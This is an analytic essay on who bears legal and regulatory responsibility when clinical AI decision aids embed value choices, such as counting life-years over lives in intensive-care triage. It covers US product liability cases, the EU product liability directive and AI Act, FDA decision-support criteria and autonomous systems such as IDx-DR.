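A court can still use the risk-utility test against a setting that does worse than an alternative on every plausible measure. Suppose an aid gives no weight to anyone over 70, and B's rival is a 69-year-old whose chance of survival the bed would raise by only 2 percentage points. If he would live another 12 years, giving him the bed saves 0.02 lives and 0.24 life-years on average, compared with 0.35 lives and 3.5 life-years for B. The court doesn't need to choose between counting lives and counting life-years, because the alternative setting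 saves more of both.

B's family could also propose an aid that makes no recommendation when the two counts disagree, but shows the clinician both results and lets her choose. This alternative is more promising than the lives setting because it doesn't simply move the harm to A. The vendor would answer that a clinician with minutes to decide bought the aid for a recommendation. The family would still have to show that she would have picked B.

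A design claim is simpler when only one patient is involved. The man with a 15% risk of prostate cancer, who would accept a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or higher, could argue that the aid should have had a field for his threshold. The field would not disadvantage other patients. The vendor's best reply would be that his doctor could have asked him about his threshold.

The restatement proposes a more lenient test for prescription drugs and devices. Their design is defective only if reasonable clinicians who knew the risks and benefits would not prescribe them to any class of patients. Few courts have adopted this test, and triage aids are not prescribed to patients. A court that applied the same idea to them would probably accept both the lives and the life-years settings, because each has support among doctors.

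### When nobody discloses the setting

A vendor that presets its aid to count life-years and displays only "Recommended: Patient A" may face a claim for failure to warn. But it probably would not have to warn Patient B. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device normally satisfies its duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can decide what to do with the information. The term comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), where the court held that a company should have warned doctors that its arthritis drug could damage a patient's eyesight. If the rule extends to hospital software, a line on the clinician's screen stating that the aid counts life-years could be enough.

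A vendor that tells only the hospital's purchasing department about a value setting may not have given adequate warning. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, even if it had already warned the surgeon. The hospital needed the information because it decided which surgeons could use the robot. A value setting may create the opposite problem, where the hospital knows about it but the clinician on duty does not. The same reasoning suggests that the vendor should inform both, because each makes a decision that depends on the setting.

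B's family would also have to prove that a warning would have changed the outcome. Some states help claimants by presuming that people heed adequate warnings. That presumption makes sense for a label that tells surgeons not to use a device on certain patients. But a clinician who reads "set to save the most life-years" can heed the message and still choose either A or B. The family would probably have to show that the clinician would have put lives ahead of life-years.

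A label is a weaker defence for a setting that is bad in every respect. Under the restatement, a maker should generally adopt a reasonable safer design rather than warn people about a dangerous one. A vendor would be unlikely to avoid liability for the rule about patients over 70 by displaying it more prominently.

### Do US courts treat software as a product?

All these claims require a product. The restatement defines one as tangible property distributed commercially, plus other items that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts usually exclude ideas and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeal court held that the book's contents were not a product. It added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be one. That remark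 would help a claim that the aid departed from its setting more than a claim that the setting itself was wrong.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is a worrying precedent for B's family. New Jersey judges used a scoring tool to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A woman sued the foundation behind the tool after a man a court had released allegedly killed her son. The federal appeal court in Philadelphia held that the tool was not a product, partly because nobody distributed it commercially and partly because it offered information and recommendations. It also thought strict liability for ideas would raise free-speech problems. A triage aid similarly weighs several factors and advises the person who decides, but a vendor normally sells it.

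*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was more favourable to claimants. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, and his mother sued. She complained about what the chatbots had told him and about choices the company had made, such as not checking users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms. The federal trial court refused to dismiss her product claims. It treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The court drew on an earlier ruling about a crash in which a Lyft app had allegedly distracted a driver.

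A value setting could be treated as either an idea or part of a product's design. The vendor would argue that "save the most life-years" is an idea, and one with serious defenders. The family could reply that the hospital staff were using a tool, not reading a book, and that the vendor made design choices when it built the priority into that tool, preset it and hid it from the screen. The family's argument seems the better one when the setting was hidden, but it is less convincing when the hospital chose the setting from a menu that explained it.

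The free-speech defence might be stronger for a chosen setting than for a chatbot. In *Garcia*, the court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that early stage of the case. It relied on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's choice of message from an AI model that makes the judgment itself. A vendor that deliberately chose life-years could argue that its aid merely carries out a human choice. But a recommendation about who gets a bed is part of medical care, which the law regulates heavily even when the care consists of words.

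The court also let the claim against Google continue, on the theory that the company had supplied a component. The mother alleged that Google contributed the underlying technology and took a substantial part in integrating it. A company that helps the vendor of a triage aid tune a language model's priorities might be liable too, though one that only sells the vendor a general model has done much less.

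*Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend in which courts examine a platform's functions and design, first in social media cases and now in AI cases. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, report that such lawsuits are becoming more common. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope.

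Clinical cases are few and don't settle the question. Mello and Guha found courts reluctant to apply product liability to software, and judges have disagreed about claims against software developers. *Lowe v. Cerner* went ahead, but it concerned a misleading screen, and a misleading screen is easier to describe as a product defect than a preference for life-years is. FDA approval can also block some state-law claims against device makers.

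### When the hospital changes the setting

A hospital that uses a product to treat patients usually isn't strictly liable for its defects. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to treat a hospital as the seller of a defective jaw implant. The family would therefore sue the vendor, and the vendor would argue that the hospital had changed the product.

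In the New York case *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker injured his hand. The maker was not liable for the design, even though it knew that buyers did this. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost part of his arm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court held that a maker may still have to warn users about the dangers of foreseeable modifications. Other states, including New Jersey, are more willing to hold a maker liable for the design itself if the maker should have foreseen the change.

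Choosing life-years from the vendor's own menu uses the aid as the vendor built it to work, unlike cutting a hole in a gate. A closer case is *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm because the noise would disturb the neighbours, and a reversing bus hit one of its drivers. The bus maker was not liable. The court reasoned that a well-informed buyer who knows about a safety option, and knows how it will use the product, may be the best judge of whether the option is worthwhile. A vendor that explained its settings to a large hospital could make the same argument, but it would be less persuasive if the buyer were a small clinic that had never opened the settings page.

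If the hospital's staff write their own instruction for a language model, such as "prefer patients who have looked after themselves", the vendor has a better defence. But a vendor that provides an empty text box for instructions can foresee that someone will enter a harmful one. Under *Liriano*, the vendor would be wise to warn the hospital and explain which kinds of instruction it has tested.

### The European Union's new rules

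EU law now largely treats software as a product. Under Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), software makers are liable without fault, whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. Information is still not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, in the case of a reader who followed a newspaper's incorrect health tip and left grated horseradish on her skin for hours. A file of the senior colleague's past decisions might count as information on its own, but once the file guides an aid's recommendations, the family can sue over the aid.

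The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive.

There is one test of defectiveness rather than three kinds of defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider what the public at large may expect, not what B expected. It takes account of how the maker presents the product, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. Claimants don't have to prove that an alternative design existed, and a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

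The public could reasonably expect an aid to follow its stated setting. It is much harder to say that the public is entitled to the lives setting, because the public includes people like A. The European test requires no formal search for a safer alternative, but applying it still means dealing with the underlying disagreement. Disclosure helps the vendor less than it might in America, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive covers damage such as B's death, but not discrimination by itself.

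Claimants get considerable help with evidence. Once B's family has made a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. That could include the history of the aid's settings and the vendor's tests of them. The court must presume that the aid was defective, unless the vendor proves otherwise, in any of these situations:

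- The vendor fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The aid breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule that it must keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. This lower standard would help a great deal if a language model had drifted from its value setting, but it does little for a claim that counting life-years is wrong in principle, because the difficulty of proving that isn't technical.

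The vendor also can't reduce what it owes the family by blaming the clinician for accepting the recommendation, or by citing a licence that gives her the final decision. If the aid was defective, the vendor is liable to the family for the full amount and has to recover any share owed by others separately. The supplier of the underlying model may not be liable if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions.

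### Does the hospital become the manufacturer?

A hospital that develops an aid for its own use is a manufacturer under the directive, and public funding doesn't exempt it. A hospital that buys an aid becomes a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the aid outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

Product safety law determines first what counts as substantial. If it sets no threshold, the change must meet two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Three examples show how this might apply:

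| What the hospital does | Is it probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Chooses life-years from the vendor's menu | No, because the vendor foresaw it |
| Raises the ceiling on life-years from 15 to 20 in a field made for this | No, for the same reason |
| Instructs the aid to favour patients who behaved well, which the vendor never considered | Yes, if it changes how the aid performs and creates a new risk for the patients it ranks low |

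The third hospital might still not count as the manufacturer, because to count, it has to make the modification outside the vendor's control. The vendor keeps control of changes that it authorises or consents to, and providing a box marked "enter your hospital's priorities" looks like consent. But the vendor could cite a recital, one of the directive's explanatory paragraphs, under which merely making it technically possible to connect another company's component isn't consent.

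The definition of control complicates this further, because a manufacturer also has control if it can supply software updates, and the vendor of a cloud-based aid always can. Read literally, the definition could keep the vendor responsible for whatever a hospital enters, and the hospital could never become the manufacturer of such an aid. A court might instead ask who controlled the particular change. That reading fits the rule's purpose better because it places liability on whoever introduced the danger, but no court has yet had the chance to adopt it.

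The answer matters most when the hospital wasn't negligent. As a manufacturer, it would be liable for a defective aid even if it had consulted its ethics committee and tested the setting carefully. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. If B lost the bed because the vendor's model underestimated B's chance of survival, the hospital's instruction about good behaviour would be irrelevant.

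### National laws and pending bills

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Deutscher Bundestag, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the bill passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the new German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so an Austrian family suing a vendor would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

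The directive does not apply in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the EU's 1985 rules, and it is still unclear whether downloaded software is a product under that Act. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review in 2025.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful against a hospital that chose a setting carelessly. It covered fault-based claims and would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove that the fault had led to the AI's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced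 AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. For now, national law governs a claim that the hospital was at fault.

Two bills in the US Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and could make a business that substantially modifies one liable as its developer. The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI, provided that they publish certain technical information. Because that protection focuses on errors, a vendor relying on it would awkwardly have to describe a priority it chose on purpose as a mistake. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse when the current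 Congress ends in January 2027.

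## When do regulators treat the aid as advice and when as a medical device?

A court can make the vendor pay after someone is harmed, but a regulator can demand evidence before any hospital uses the aid. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate the aid only if it is a device, which roughly means a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision aids from that definition, mainly those whose advice a clinician can check for herself.

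The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) sets out how the agency reads the Act. It isn't binding, and a court could read the Act differently. The FDA doesn't appear to have classified an aid with a deliberately chosen value setting, so the classifications that follow are inferences.

### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. The FDA applies them to each function separately, so one product can contain an exempt list of options and a regulated alarm.

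| Criterion | What it requires | What changed from the 2022 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excluded inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing | Occasional measurements, such as routine vital signs, usually don't count as a pattern |
| 2. Permitted inputs | It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines | Clinicians need not normally discuss the information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
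| 3. Advice | It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgment | A single recommendation still fails, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" |
| 4. Independent review | The professional can review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Vendors can disclose less detail, and the FDA now considers time pressure here instead of under criterion 3 |

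*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the change to criterion 3 as perhaps the most significant. In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer, or a risk score for a particular disease, as a device. It now exercises "enforcement discretion" over some of this software, meaning the software is still legally a device but the agency chooses not to apply the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw this leniency. The agency also made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

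Software that meets all four criteria can still be regulated as a device. It is never exempt if it meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of devices, and the health secretary can revoke an exemption if a function is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

### A ranked list for a clinician

Suppose a clinic's aid uses a man's age, family history and latest blood test to list three options: biopsy, a scan and monitoring. It ranks biopsy first and displays the assumption behind the ranking, that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

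This aid is probably exempt. It reads a test result and doesn't analyse an image, so it meets criterion 1. The FDA expressly accepts a prioritised list of options under criterion 3, and the man's doctor has days to think about it. For the exemption to apply, she must also be able to see how the aid produced the ranking. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks cancer drugs is exempt because it shows the clinician the basis of the ranking and the studies behind it. In another, software that ranks depression treatments is a device, partly because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

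Both examples concern evidence, and the guidance doesn't mention value settings. But a doctor can't review this ranking without knowing the nine-to-one ratio, because a different ratio could put monitoring first. An aid that discloses every study but not its value setting therefore probably fails criterion 4.

The vendor makes this assessment itself and doesn't have to apply for the exemption, so the FDA may never see the aid or learn whether the screen shows the ratio.

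### A single recommendation chosen on value grounds

If the screen shows only "biopsy", the aid fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific answer instead of options. Enforcement discretion doesn't cover it, because a value-dependent decision has, by definition, more than one medically acceptable option. The FDA would regulate this aid much as it would have in 2022.

The vendor could avoid the problem by printing "2. Monitoring" underneath. This small change would help the man with a 15% risk, whose doctor might otherwise never have mentioned monitoring. It would help less if doctors simply took the first item on the list, a tendency the FDA calls automation bias and considers under criterion 4.

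The agency's examples make the rule less clear. The FDA webinar slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) give the example of software that assigns a patient with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. The slides describe this software as having one clinically appropriate output, although competent doctors often disagree about who should see a surgeon. A vendor could cite this example to argue that the FDA interprets that phrase loosely.

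Another example is a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that considers "patient preferences". If preferences can change the plan, more than one plan must have been medically acceptable beforehand. Perhaps the FDA means that only one option is appropriate once the patient's wishes are known. On that reading, an aid could give monitoring as its only recommendation to the man who wants a biopsy only if his risk is 20% or more. The same argument would not work for an aid set to copy a colleague, because her fear of missing a cancer doesn't make monitoring inappropriate for him.

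### Can one person's values be an accepted source?

The guidance comes closest to allowing a chosen clinician's values where it exempts order sets (prepared bundles of tests and treatments) "tailored for a particular condition, disease, or clinician preference". The exemption is limited because the sets must be evidence-based and the clinician still chooses among them. One example is a group of standard orders for patients entering critical care, which covers what to do for a patient who already has a bed.

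Criterion 2 is a greater obstacle. The FDA wants accepted sources to support the relevance of the information software uses. It defines these as sources of knowledge and practices that are "widely recognized and accepted" in medicine or science and supported by evidence, such as peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and authoritative consensus documents. A senior colleague's view that life-years matter most does not meet this definition. In another example, software that bases a specific diagnosis on information from unverifiable sources remains a device, which Faruq and Deoras attribute to criterion 2.

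The vendor could answer that criterion 2 covers the information an aid analyses, while a value setting is part of the method of analysis. The FDA lists an "expert panel" among the approaches that software may rely on, so expert judgment can't be disqualifying in itself, although an aid that mirrors one colleague doesn't fit that example well. The vendor's argument is fairly convincing when the setting is a number in a formula. It is weaker when a language model works from a file of the colleague's past decisions, because the file is then information the model analyses.

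The FDA evidently wrote this test with facts in mind. Researchers can verify that a blood test predicts cancer, but for a value setting they can verify only that the aid copies the colleague accurately. A setting taken from a published triage guideline would be more likely to pass, because the guideline is an accepted source. Values that an institution has endorsed therefore pass more easily than one person's values, whichever are better.

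### The intensive-care bed

The aid that chooses between A and B is almost certainly a device, whatever its setting. The FDA does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Ranking A first and B second instead of naming only A would not change this. If the aid reads continuous data from bedside monitors, it also fails criterion 1.

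The FDA classes its closest example, a stroke algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre, as a device. Its treatment of software that predicts death depends heavily on timing. The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant if doctors use it to plan ahead. It does not extend that discretion to software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

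The value setting may be the only part of the bed aid that a clinician can review in a hurry. She can read "counts life-years" in a second and disagree at once, so displaying the setting is worthwhile. But she can't check at 3 a.m. whether B's chance of survival is really 70%, so the display doesn't exempt the aid from regulation as a medical device.

A vendor might instead argue that the aid only manages beds and so falls under a separate exclusion in the Cures Act for administrative software, which mentions admissions. This argument is weak because the aid predicts how much each patient would gain from intensive care and recommends who should get it. A display that counts free beds would fit the exclusion much better.

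The hospital's role is harder to classify, because device status depends mainly on what the maker intends. Suppose a vendor sells an exempt aid for planning non-urgent care, and a hospital adapts it to allocate its last bed. The FDA generally doesn't treat clinicians as manufacturers when they alter software solely for their own practice, but it is unclear whether this policy covers a hospital that configures an aid for its whole staff.

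### A preference predictor for a family

Criterion 3 covers only advice to health professionals. According to the FDA, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers will "meet the definition of a device". A P4 that advises a son to refuse CPR for his mother would probably be a device. The agency says it will apply its existing policies to such tools. These policies leave many low-risk apps alone, but a tool that helps decide whether to attempt resuscitation is not low-risk.

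The developer could argue that the P4 predicts a wish and has nothing to do with disease. "She would refuse CPR" is a statement about the mother, not advice to withhold treatment. That distinction seems weak if the developer markets the P4 for deciding whether to withhold CPR. Marchegiani's search tool is more likely to escape regulation because it only finds and displays what the patient wrote. Software that helps a healthy person draft an advance directive is also more likely to escape it, since it resembles software for writing a will.

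A P4 for doctors would not automatically be exempt either. Patients' wishes are a normal part of clinical conversation, but no accepted source yet supports using a patient's old emails to predict them. Some of these decisions are also urgent, like the 4 a.m. decision about Bucilla Stephenson's breathing tube.

### What device status does to a lawsuit

Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A damages award under state law can count as such a requirement, and federal law then preempts, or blocks, the claim. The Supreme Court has made preemption depend on how closely the FDA reviewed the device.

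Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after a wire in her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996). The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for full premarket approval. The court let her claims proceed, largely because the FDA had checked the pacemaker for equivalence and had not set safety requirements for its design.

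*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had premarket approval. It burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The court held that federal law blocked his claims about the design and labelling, because the FDA had approved both and the maker could not change them without permission. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements.

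| Status of the aid | Federal review before sale | Can B's family claim that the design was defective? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | None | Yes, if state law allows it |
| Device under enforcement discretion | None | Probably, because no federal requirement specific to the aid exists |
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with an existing device | Usually, under *Lohr* |
| De Novo authorisation | Safety and effectiveness of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | Unsettled |
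| Premarket approval | Detailed review of safety and effectiveness | Generally not, under *Riegel* |

The bed aid would probably not get the protection of *Riegel*. In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that predicts sepsis, through the De Novo route, which a bed aid might also take. Makers can argue that De Novo review deserves the same protection as premarket approval because it also examines safety, but the Supreme Court has not decided this.

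If the bed aid did have premarket approval, liability would depend heavily on what caused the harm. If the FDA had approved a ceiling of 15 further years of life and a manufacturing fault made the aid use 20, B's family could sue because the aid departed from the approved design. If the aid counted life-years exactly as approved, *Riegel* would block a claim that it should have counted lives, because a state court would have to overrule the FDA to uphold it. The hospital would have less protection, because a claim that it chose carelessly among the approved settings concerns its own conduct and imposes no requirement on the device.

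Exempt aids, by contrast, get no federal review and no federal protection from lawsuits. B's family could sue but would have less evidence, because the FDA would have no file on the aid's testing and the vendor would have no duty to report injuries. The family could not sue simply because the vendor wrongly treated the aid as exempt, since only the federal government can enforce the device law directly. Some state courts, however, accept a violation as evidence of negligence.

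### The federal rule on disclosure

A different federal office, ONC, has been responsible for telling hospitals how their decision support works. ONC sets the standards for certified patient-record software and wrote HTI-5, the rule that removes the list of 31 facts about each predictive tool. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, gives HTI-5's main effective date as 28 December 2026, so the list still applies for a few more weeks.

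Vendors will also no longer be required to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept to its plan for the AI list even though, as Nonalgorithmic reports, a large majority of public comments opposed that plan.

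ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The first reason is a problem for the FDA's Criterion 4, which exempts software because a clinician *can* review the basis for its advice. If clinicians seldom do, that safeguard hardly exists in practice. The last reason is incomplete because the FDA doesn't review exempt tools.

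Some comments said that the list was mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. Its usefulness for a value setting was always limited, because it covered a tool's funding, purpose, training data and performance but had no item directly about how the tool traded one good against another. A vendor could have completed all 31 items without mentioning life-years. A hospital that now writes its own list into a contract can add an item on these trade-offs.

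Outside checks can reveal priorities that a label omits. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance and vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The gap doesn't prove that the payments influenced the AI, but a hospital would want to know about both the gap and the payments. The figures are public only because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them.

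### Aids built on generative AI

FDA's guidance on decision support lists AI techniques among the approaches software may rely on, but it doesn't discuss language models, although many aids that copy a person's values use them. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper about devices that use such models. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

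The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what happens if someone relies on an incorrect output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The second measure is a poor fit for value settings. When the aid correctly applies the life-years setting and recommends A, the output isn't incorrect, but B may die because of it. A regulator would also need to ask what happens to patients when the aid works as configured.

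An aid's vendor often builds on another company's language model, and an update to that model could change how closely the aid follows its value setting. The paper does address this problem. According to Covington, the FDA expects the maker of the finished device to evaluate that device, and asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates. Makers could check for changes with little effort by running a fixed set of value-dependent cases before and after every update.

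Formal rules may take a while. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is a good argument about survival estimates, but a hospital that writes its own value setting knows more about that setting than the maker does.

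### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about French prescribing software, the Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to warn a doctor about drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that give similar warnings.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the main question is how strictly to regulate the aid. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, which already requires review by an independent body. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The bed aid would probably be in class III. So would a family's P4 that predicts whether someone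 would refuse CPR, if it counts as a device at all. Whether the clinician sees one option or a ranked list matters much less than in the United States.

EU certification doesn't protect the vendor from liability as *Riegel* might in the US. The EU's product liability directive excuses a vendor when the defect results from obeying a legal requirement, but no device rule requires an aid to count life-years.

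The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that needs independent review as a medical device and, on a separate list of uses, systems for triaging emergency patients. An amendment has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The bed aid might qualify on both grounds, in which case the earlier date could apply. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed relaxing Rule 11 and exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct duties, but neither change appears to have become law.

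The AI Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The hospital must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. None of these duties explicitly concerns values, but a clinician can hardly interpret "Recommended: Patient A" without knowing what the aid counts. For uses listed in the Act, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If B had survived and asked for one, an honest explanation would have had to mention life-years.

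A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. As under the product liability directive, choosing life-years from the vendor's menu would not qualify, but an instruction to favour patients who behaved well might. A hospital also takes on these duties if it turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system, for example by instructing it to allocate intensive-care beds.

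The AI Act, unlike the directive, assigns the maker's duties regardless of whether the vendor kept control of the aid. A hospital that wrote its own instruction for a cloud-based aid could therefore have those duties while the vendor remained the only manufacturer under the liability directive. B's family would then have a product claim against the vendor, but even if the hospital had breached the AI Act, they would need national negligence law to make it pay.

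## Who answers when no clinician checks the output?

Suppose the hospital stops asking a clinician to approve each recommendation, which makes the aid autonomous software. The aid, still set to count life-years, assigns the last intensive-care bed to A without anyone looking at B's case, and B dies.

Some medical software already produces output that no clinician checks. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* contrasts a tool that shows a radiologist how likely an X-ray is to be abnormal with one that identifies normal X-rays and reports on them itself. ChestLink, which is approved in the European Union, is the second kind.

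### What B's family loses

The malpractice tests mostly judge a person's decision. *Jones* protects a doctor who exercised her judgment, and *Bolitho* lets a court consider what a doctor would have done if she had attended. Without a treating clinician, B's family has nobody whose judgment a court can test. They also lose the simplest claim against the hospital, because vicarious liability requires a negligent individual. They cannot sue the aid either, because software is not a legal person. It also has no money to pay damages and no licence for a medical board to suspend.

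The family can still sue the hospital for letting the aid run unsupervised, and the vendor for negligence or a defective product. The vendor loses some of its defences when no clinician checks the output. The developer in *Sampson* could point to a licence that left the final decision to physicians, but that doesn't help if no physician makes the decision. The learned intermediary rule, which normally lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient, also depends on a doctor being involved. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the rule works differently when a chatbot advises patients directly.

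A court could still ask whether competent doctors would have accepted the aid's choice. If they would have, giving the bed to A would probably remain defensible. But courts defer to doctors partly because a professional has considered the patient, and the hospital arranged things so that no professional would. A judge might therefore want better reasons from the hospital than from a clinician who made the same choice. This is an inference, as no court appears to have considered an autonomous aid with a chosen value setting.

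### A maker that accepted liability

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, was the first autonomous AI system that the FDA authorised. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, as NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *No Doctor Needed?* (2023) describes it, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, they should repeat the test in a year.

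Its inventor, the ophthalmologist Michael Abramoff, thinks doctors should be liable for their own medical decisions. But he argues that a primary care doctor who uses his system has outsourced the decision, so the AI's creator should be liable for its performance. Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* reports that his company took this position early and that it later became American Medical Association policy. Imaging Technology News reports that the company also bought insurance to cover injuries to patients.

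The referral threshold reflects value choices about how severe the disease must be before a patient needs a specialist and how readily the software should report disease when the photographs are ambiguous. In the trial that supported its 2018 authorisation, the software missed 25 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of 621 people without it. A more sensitive setting would have missed fewer people but referred more people unnecessarily to specialists, who already had long waiting lists.

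The maker made both choices, and the clinic can't change them, so the maker is clearly the one a patient should sue, but the patient might not win. Suppose a man has mild retinopathy, and the software correctly tells him to come back in a year. His eyes deteriorate unusually fast, and he loses some of his sight after eight months. Abramoff's promise covers the system's performance, and the system performed as intended. The AMA's 2019 policy similarly covers liability arising directly from "system failure or misdiagnosis", and neither happened here.

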